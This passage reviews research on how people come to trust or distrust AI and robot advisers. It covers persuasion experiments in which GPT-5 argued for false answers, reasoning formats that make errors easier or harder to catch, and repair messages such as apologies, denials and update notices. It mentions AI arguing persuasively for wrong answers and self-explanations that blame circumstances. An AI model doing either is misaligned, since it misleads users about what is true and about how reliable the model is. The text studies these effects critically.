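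The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers and gave everyone feedback. Across all conversations, people ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's answer 65% of the time. In the last conversation, people ended up with GPT-5's answer 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants did not know which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those with GPT-5 correctly guessed it was an AI. Human advisers may have gained less from a good record because they often could not explain the right answers well. When arguing for a right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.

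These assistants had instructions to persuade, which ordinary assistants usually do not have, and conversations in the first experiment averaged only 1.2 minutes. None of the experiments followed an assistant that became reliable again after a run of errors, so they do not show how quickly people would rely on it again.

### What makes a written explanation possible to check

Readers can judge an argument better when they already know something about the question. Jones and colleagues combined the first conversations from all four experiments with the last conversations from the first, second and fourth. In these conversations, people could not tell from the assistant's record whether it was right. The researchers estimated that, for a person who was 90% sure of their first answer, the AI was about 17 percentage points more likely to succeed when it argued for the truth than when it argued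 for a false answer. For a person who was 50% sure, the difference was about one point. The advantage for true arguments came mostly from people who were confident in a correct answer and resisted false arguments.

An assistant's argument can contain clues to whether its answer is right. In the third experiment, the assistant persuaded people who got no feedback in 81% of early disagreements when it argued for a right answer and 48% when it argued for a wrong one. There was no such gap when it only stated its answer (25% and 32%), so something in the conversations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. However, participants had been fairly sure of their own answers to these questions.

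Some false answers are hard to defend. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9, which a reader can confirm by doubling once. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it gave up its position in 54% of conversations. Another question was which would be smoother, a billiard ball or the Earth reduced to the same size. While arguing for the right answer, GPT-5 repeatedly gave Mount Everest's height at that scale as about 0.15 mm, when it should be about 0.04 mm. Readers cannot catch this error by reading closely unless they know the sizes of Everest and the Earth.

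The layout of the steps may also matter. Lim and colleagues showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats. The reasoning always led to the right answer, but the researchers had put one mistake into some of the examples. Participants pointed out any mistake they saw and later chose their favorite format.

| Format | Preferred by | Saw a mistake where there was none | Found the real mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
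| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Ordered subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Most common of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |

The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was much worse for checking than plain steps. But it led in popularity by only 13 people to 11, and the false alarm rates for these two formats are consistent with 5 and 2 people out of 26. For factual questions, Lim and colleagues put mistakes only into the subproblem and template formats, so some of the differences in how often people found a mistake may come from the questions.

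## How trust is repaired after errors

In the baggage experiment, agreement with the AI recovered once its answers were correct again, without any message about its errors. Telling users about the errors, or explaining why they happened, might also repair trust.

Suppose the software has mislabelled three umbrella handles as knives. Its developers could retrain it, so that the screener sees it label the next few handles correctly. The software could display an apology, a denial of fault, a promise of better results or an announcement of a new version. Or the screener could learn the cause of the errors, for example that the software confuses handles with blades in tightly packed bags.

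Learning why the software made past errors teaches the screener about the system as a whole, and could help them predict which later labels will be wrong. The saliency map or similar examples shown with every bag explain only that bag's label, and the screener sees them before knowing whether the label is right.

### Four messages after the same errors

In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) compared four repair messages (an apology, a denial, a promise and a notice of a model update) with no message. Half of the 300 participants judged an AI's labels for shapes, and half judged its labels for animals. In each task, a different group of 30 people saw each message, and another 30 saw none.

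Some pictures showed familiar things, such as a rectangle or a horse, so participants could see when the AI was wrong. Others showed shapes the researchers had invented, with names like "Pyrangle" and "Scleratice", or obscure animals such as the markhor and the perentie. Participants could not judge those labels themselves, so accepting them was a test of trust. Participants got no feedback.

Participants saw the 30 pictures in three blocks of ten. The AI was right 80% of the time in the first block, 20% in the second and 80% in the third. (The paper also describes a "sole mistake" in each of the first and third blocks, but 80% accuracy on ten pictures would mean two mistakes.) Participants said whether they thought each label was accurate, and after each block they filled in a 12-item trust questionnaire scored from 1 to 7. The repair message appeared between the second and third blocks.

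As intended, participants could spot the errors in labels for familiar pictures. They correctly judged 99.7% of the labels for familiar shapes and 90.4% of those for familiar animals. For unfamiliar shapes and animals, they correctly judged 49.8% and 49.2%, about the same as guessing.

People used the AI's accuracy on familiar pictures to judge its labels for unfamiliar ones. The odds of accepting a label for an unfamiliar shape were 1.62 times as high if the AI had just been right rather than wrong about a familiar shape. If people accepted 50% of labels after an error, they would accept about 62% after a right answer. The reported ratio for animals was 1.56, although the published coefficient implies 1.78. The analysis did not adjust for the block, so some of this effect may reflect a general loss of trust during the bad block rather than a reaction to the latest answer. Participants still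 judged unfamiliar labels no better than chance, so the strategy helped them little overall.

During the bad block, average trust fell from 3.94 to 3.20 in the shape task and from 4.42 to 3.72 in the animal task. The AI then improved by the same amount for every group, but some groups regained more trust than others. The table shows the difference in final trust between each group and the group that received no message, adjusted for earlier trust and general attitude to automation. The figures are derived from comparisons reported by Pareek and colleagues.

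| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

The update notice raised trust by about as much as the errors had lowered it. Trust in the group that saw it ended above its level in the first block, whereas without a message trust recovered only partly.

The evidence for the other messages is weaker. The update notice did significantly better than no message, a promise or a denial. The apology did significantly better than the denial, but its advantage of about 0.3 points over no message could be due to chance. The denial came last in both tasks, but the paper reports no significant difference between it and no message, so the paper's conclusion that denial made distrust worse rests partly on what participants wrote.

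Participants' comments suggest why a denial might fail. They had watched the AI misname common shapes and animals, so some found its claim that it was not at fault deceptive. One person doubted the AI's promise because they had assumed it "was doing its best already", and another thought a machine's promise could not be authentic. When the AI apologized, some thought it seemed regretful and gave it a second chance, while one wrote that the apology had no influence because the AI had no feelings.

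Pareek and colleagues suggest that the update notice worked partly because it implied that the cause of the errors, such as a faulty algorithm or bad training data, no longer applied. That would give people a reason to discount the errors they had just seen, because an older version of the system had made them.

But the AI was a simulation with answers fixed in advance, and the "update" was only a message and a six-second pause. Its accuracy rose at the same point for everyone, including people who had received an apology or no message. Those who believed the notice were right to expect better answers, although no update had caused the improvement. No group kept seeing errors after the notice, so the experiment cannot show how much trust the notice would have restored in a system that had not improved, or for how long.

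The pause may also have contributed to the effect, since only the update group had to wait. Every message began by acknowledging that participants had lost trust and ended with a hope that they could trust the AI again. Comparing a message with no message therefore tests these opening and closing lines along with the main content, while comparing the messages with each other comes closer to isolating the apology, denial, promise or notice.

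The researchers recorded whether people accepted each label, but reported only how the messages affected questionnaire answers. Participants who had read about an update said they trusted the AI more, but it is unknown whether they also accepted more of its labels for unfamiliar pictures. Other experiments have found large differences between reported trust and reliance.

Among people who reported the same trust after the bad block, those who had trusted the AI one point more in the first block, before the errors, also ended up trusting it almost half a point more.

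### Explaining why a system makes errors

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports early experiments that measured both trust and reliance. Students looked at slides of terrain and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with help from an automated aid. They considered the aid trustworthy at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had been told why the aid might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, "even when the trust was unwarranted".

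Knowing why a system errs could help people recognise when it is likely to fail, so that they rely on it selectively. It could also make errors seem understandable, so that people forgive them and rely on the system more in general. Only selective reliance protects people from a poor system. Dzindolet and colleagues found an increase in unwarranted trust, which suggests that at least some of the effect was forgiveness.

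### Explanations from robots

More recently, researchers have tracked people's trust in robots across successive failures. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate. They could put out some fires alone but needed the robot's help with others. Halfway through, the robot declined to come. Half of the players saw only the message "I'm busy." The others read that the robot first had to help someone leave the building. In both versions, the robot returned after 30 seconds and the rest of the game was the same.

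| Trust rating, 1–10 | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Reason given | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The reason did little to prevent the initial fall in trust, but trust recovered almost completely among players who had read it. Their final rating was significantly higher than the other group's. Webb and colleagues suggest that people first react emotionally to a refusal and later judge it more calmly. If they are right, a researcher who measured trust only immediately after the explanation would have concluded that it had failed.

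A longer trust questionnaire, which players completed before and after the game, gives weaker evidence that the explanation helped. Scores fell by 6.4 points among players told "I'm busy" and by 5.8 points among those given the reason. Webb and colleagues stress that only the larger fall was statistically significant, but the two falls are nearly equal. The repeated ratings are more convincing, though they come from only 19 people in each group. Part of the explanation's benefit may also have come from courtesy, since "I'm busy" is a curt reply to a request for help with a fire.

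The robot had not made an error, either. A refusal raises doubts about whether a teammate shares the player's goals, while a false alarm raises doubts about the software's ability. Explaining an error may repair less trust than explaining a refusal, because a good reason can show that the refusal was right but cannot make a wrong label correct.

Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, studied ordinary mistakes. Each of their 54 participants solved six shape puzzles with a one-armed robot, taking turns to place pieces. The robot failed once in each of the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. It froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a piece in the wrong place, or failed to grip a piece and carried on as if it were holding it.

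After one failure, the robot gave no sign that anything had happened. After another, it apologised and said that something might have gone wrong. After a third, it apologised and named the fault, for example that it had not fully closed its gripper. When the fault it named was a misplaced or dropped piece, it also corrected the mistake. The order of these responses varied between participants, who rated how reliable, consistent, competent and skilled the robot seemed.

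When the robot misplaced or dropped a piece, both messages led to higher trust than silence did. Naming the cause did not raise trust significantly more than the vague message, even though the robot also corrected the mistake. After the robot froze, neither message made a significant difference, perhaps because the problem resolved itself and left participants nothing to fix.

These results suggest that acknowledging a failure may matter more than explaining it. But both messages contained an apology, so the apology could have produced the benefit. The researchers had also told participants that the robot could detect some of its own mistakes, which may have made its silence look like a second failure. With 54 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from naming the cause. Tabatabaei and colleagues also cite work by LeMasurier and colleagues in which detailed explanations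 did better than general acknowledgements.

### When the system fails again

A message meant to repair trust is harder to believe if the system soon makes another mistake. *Robot* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2023) describes an experiment by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert in which 240 people worked with a robot that made repeated mistakes. After a mistake, the robot offered an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. By the third mistake, none of these had fully restored people's belief that the robot was trustworthy.

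Robert compared the result to the rule "three strikes and you're out", but the result does not show that trust can never recover after a third error. Webb and colleagues point out that the robot kept making mistakes, so there may have been too little time for trust to return between them. Pareek and colleagues gave people ten more labels from an improved AI after the bad block, and found that trust recovered substantially even though the AI had made far more than three errors.

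Trust does not necessarily fall further with each failure. In the puzzle experiment, average trust dropped from 6.66 to 5.69 out of 7 after the robot's first failure, but did not fall significantly further after the second or third. Trust did not differ significantly between participants who saw the same failure three times and those who saw three different failures, although varied failures made the robot seem less intelligent after the second failure.

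Promises are especially vulnerable to later failures because the next few decisions can prove them false. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe two experiments on promises made by robots. In one, Karli and colleagues found that a promise to do better increased trust more than an explanation of the failure did. In the other, Nesset and colleagues found that trust fell further when a robot made a promise and then failed again than when it offered no response. In the labelling experiment, the promise neither helped nor harmed on average, even though the AI improved afterwards.

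People's existing attitudes may explain some of this variation. In *Having the Right Attitude*, Esterwood and Robert proposed that people's attitudes to robots affect how well trust repair works, and tested this with 100 people and three violations of trust. According to the summary in the CPS-VO research archive, attitudes did affect repair, particularly after the second violation, and they affected the success of promises most. A promise could therefore have an average effect near zero because it reassures some people and irritates others.

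### Preferred apologies

Chatbots often apologise, and they can add a reason or an expression of sympathy. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) asked 162 people which kind of apology they preferred. Participants read conversations in which a fictional user called Alice caught a chatbot making a mistake. The chatbot suggested nursing or teaching to her because of a gender stereotype, cited an article that did not exist, or gave the wrong time for a reservation.

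Participants then chose between two apologies, each followed by the same correction. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry." An empathic apology described how the mistake might have affected Alice, such as by wasting her time on a false reference. An explanatory apology gave a cause for the mistake, such as failing to account for a difference in time zones.

| Mistake | Most preferred | Least preferred | Clear differences |
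|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reservation time | Explanatory | Rote | All three comparisons |
| Gender stereotype | Empathic | Rote | Empathic over both others |
| Invented article | Explanatory | Rote | None |

About half of the people who chose an explanatory apology said they valued the explanation, but about 12% of those who rejected one described it as an excuse or an attempt to shift blame. This complaint arose particularly with the stereotyped suggestion, which the chatbot attributed to biases in its training data. Some people preferred rote apologies, mostly because they were short.

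These choices show which apology people preferred, but not whether it repaired trust. Every option included an apology, the correction always succeeded, and Alice was always satisfied with it. Ashktorab and colleagues also asked whether people would trust the chatbot to answer correctly next time, but they used the answers to compare mistakes rather than apologies. People were more willing to trust the chatbot after the wrong reservation time than after the stereotype or the invented article.

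People could even prefer an explanation that lowers their trust. The explanation for the invented article was that the chatbot produces answers from patterns in its training data without checking them in real time. A reader might appreciate this honesty and reasonably trust the next reference less.

An explanation that sounds like an excuse might also restore trust. Webb and colleagues describe an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's instructions while navigating. Blaming external factors repaired trust best, and admitting a failure of integrity repaired it least. A developer who chose explanations for their effect on trust would have a reason to blame circumstances even when they were not the cause.

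### When repair is warranted

The main objection to designing systems that repair trust is that a message can change what people think of a system without changing how well it works. This objection applies even to messages that people find sincere and helpful.

As a made-up example based on the labelling task, suppose people accept 50% of the AI's labels for unfamiliar pictures, and an update notice raises this to 70% for right and wrong labels alike. If the AI is now right 80% of the time, they will correctly judge 62% of its labels instead of 50%. If it is still right only 20% of the time, the notice will reduce their accuracy to 38%.

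Leaving trust low also deprives people of good advice, as happened to the students who distrusted reliable aids after seeing errors and the forecasters who abandoned a better algorithm. Repair is therefore warranted when people trust a system less than its current performance justifies. The size of the fall in trust is not enough to determine this, because people may have trusted the system too much before the errors.

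For the same reason, restoring trust to its original level is not always the right goal. Webb and colleagues use the term "satisficing trust" for a level good enough for a team to keep working, and they note that aiming for it may avoid the risks of overtrust. In the labelling experiment, the AI was equally accurate in the first and last blocks, and participants had seen it fail badly in between. Yet those who had read the update notice trusted it more at the end than at the start. That would be reasonable if the new version were better than the original, but its answers gave no evidence that it was.

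Developers need evidence that a system's errors are unlikely to recur before they encourage people to trust it again. Esterwood similarly concludes from the work with 240 people that a robot should have mastered a new task before it tries to repair trust. A notice about updated baggage software could report how the new version performed on a test set of umbrella handles, including those the old version mistook for knives. Screeners would learn more from this than from being told only that the software had been updated. If the developers have not found the cause of the errors, a warning would be more useful than reassurance.

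The stated cause also has to be the real one. In the firefighting game, the robot was in fact helping someone out of the building, so the players who forgave its refusal had a good reason. A language model's explanation of its own mistake is less reliable, because it may not reflect how the model produced the error. Developers can test a suspected cause by changing it and checking whether the errors stop.

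Even when an error has been correctly explained and fixed, more trust is justified only in the cases the fix affects. If developers have stopped the software from confusing handles with knives, screeners have a reason to believe more of its alarms, but no new reason to believe it when it reports a bag as clear. A general notice that the software has improved would encourage them to trust both kinds of result more.

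People may extend their trust too far even without such a notice. Participants in the labelling task judged the AI on pictures they recognised and applied that judgement to pictures they did not. Pareek and colleagues warn that this misleads people when the AI's accuracy differs between the two. They suggest showing users familiar cases on which the AI is about as accurate as it is on unfamiliar ones. Otherwise, if a system improved only on the easy bags, where screeners can see for themselves that it is right, they would also trust it again on the hard ones.
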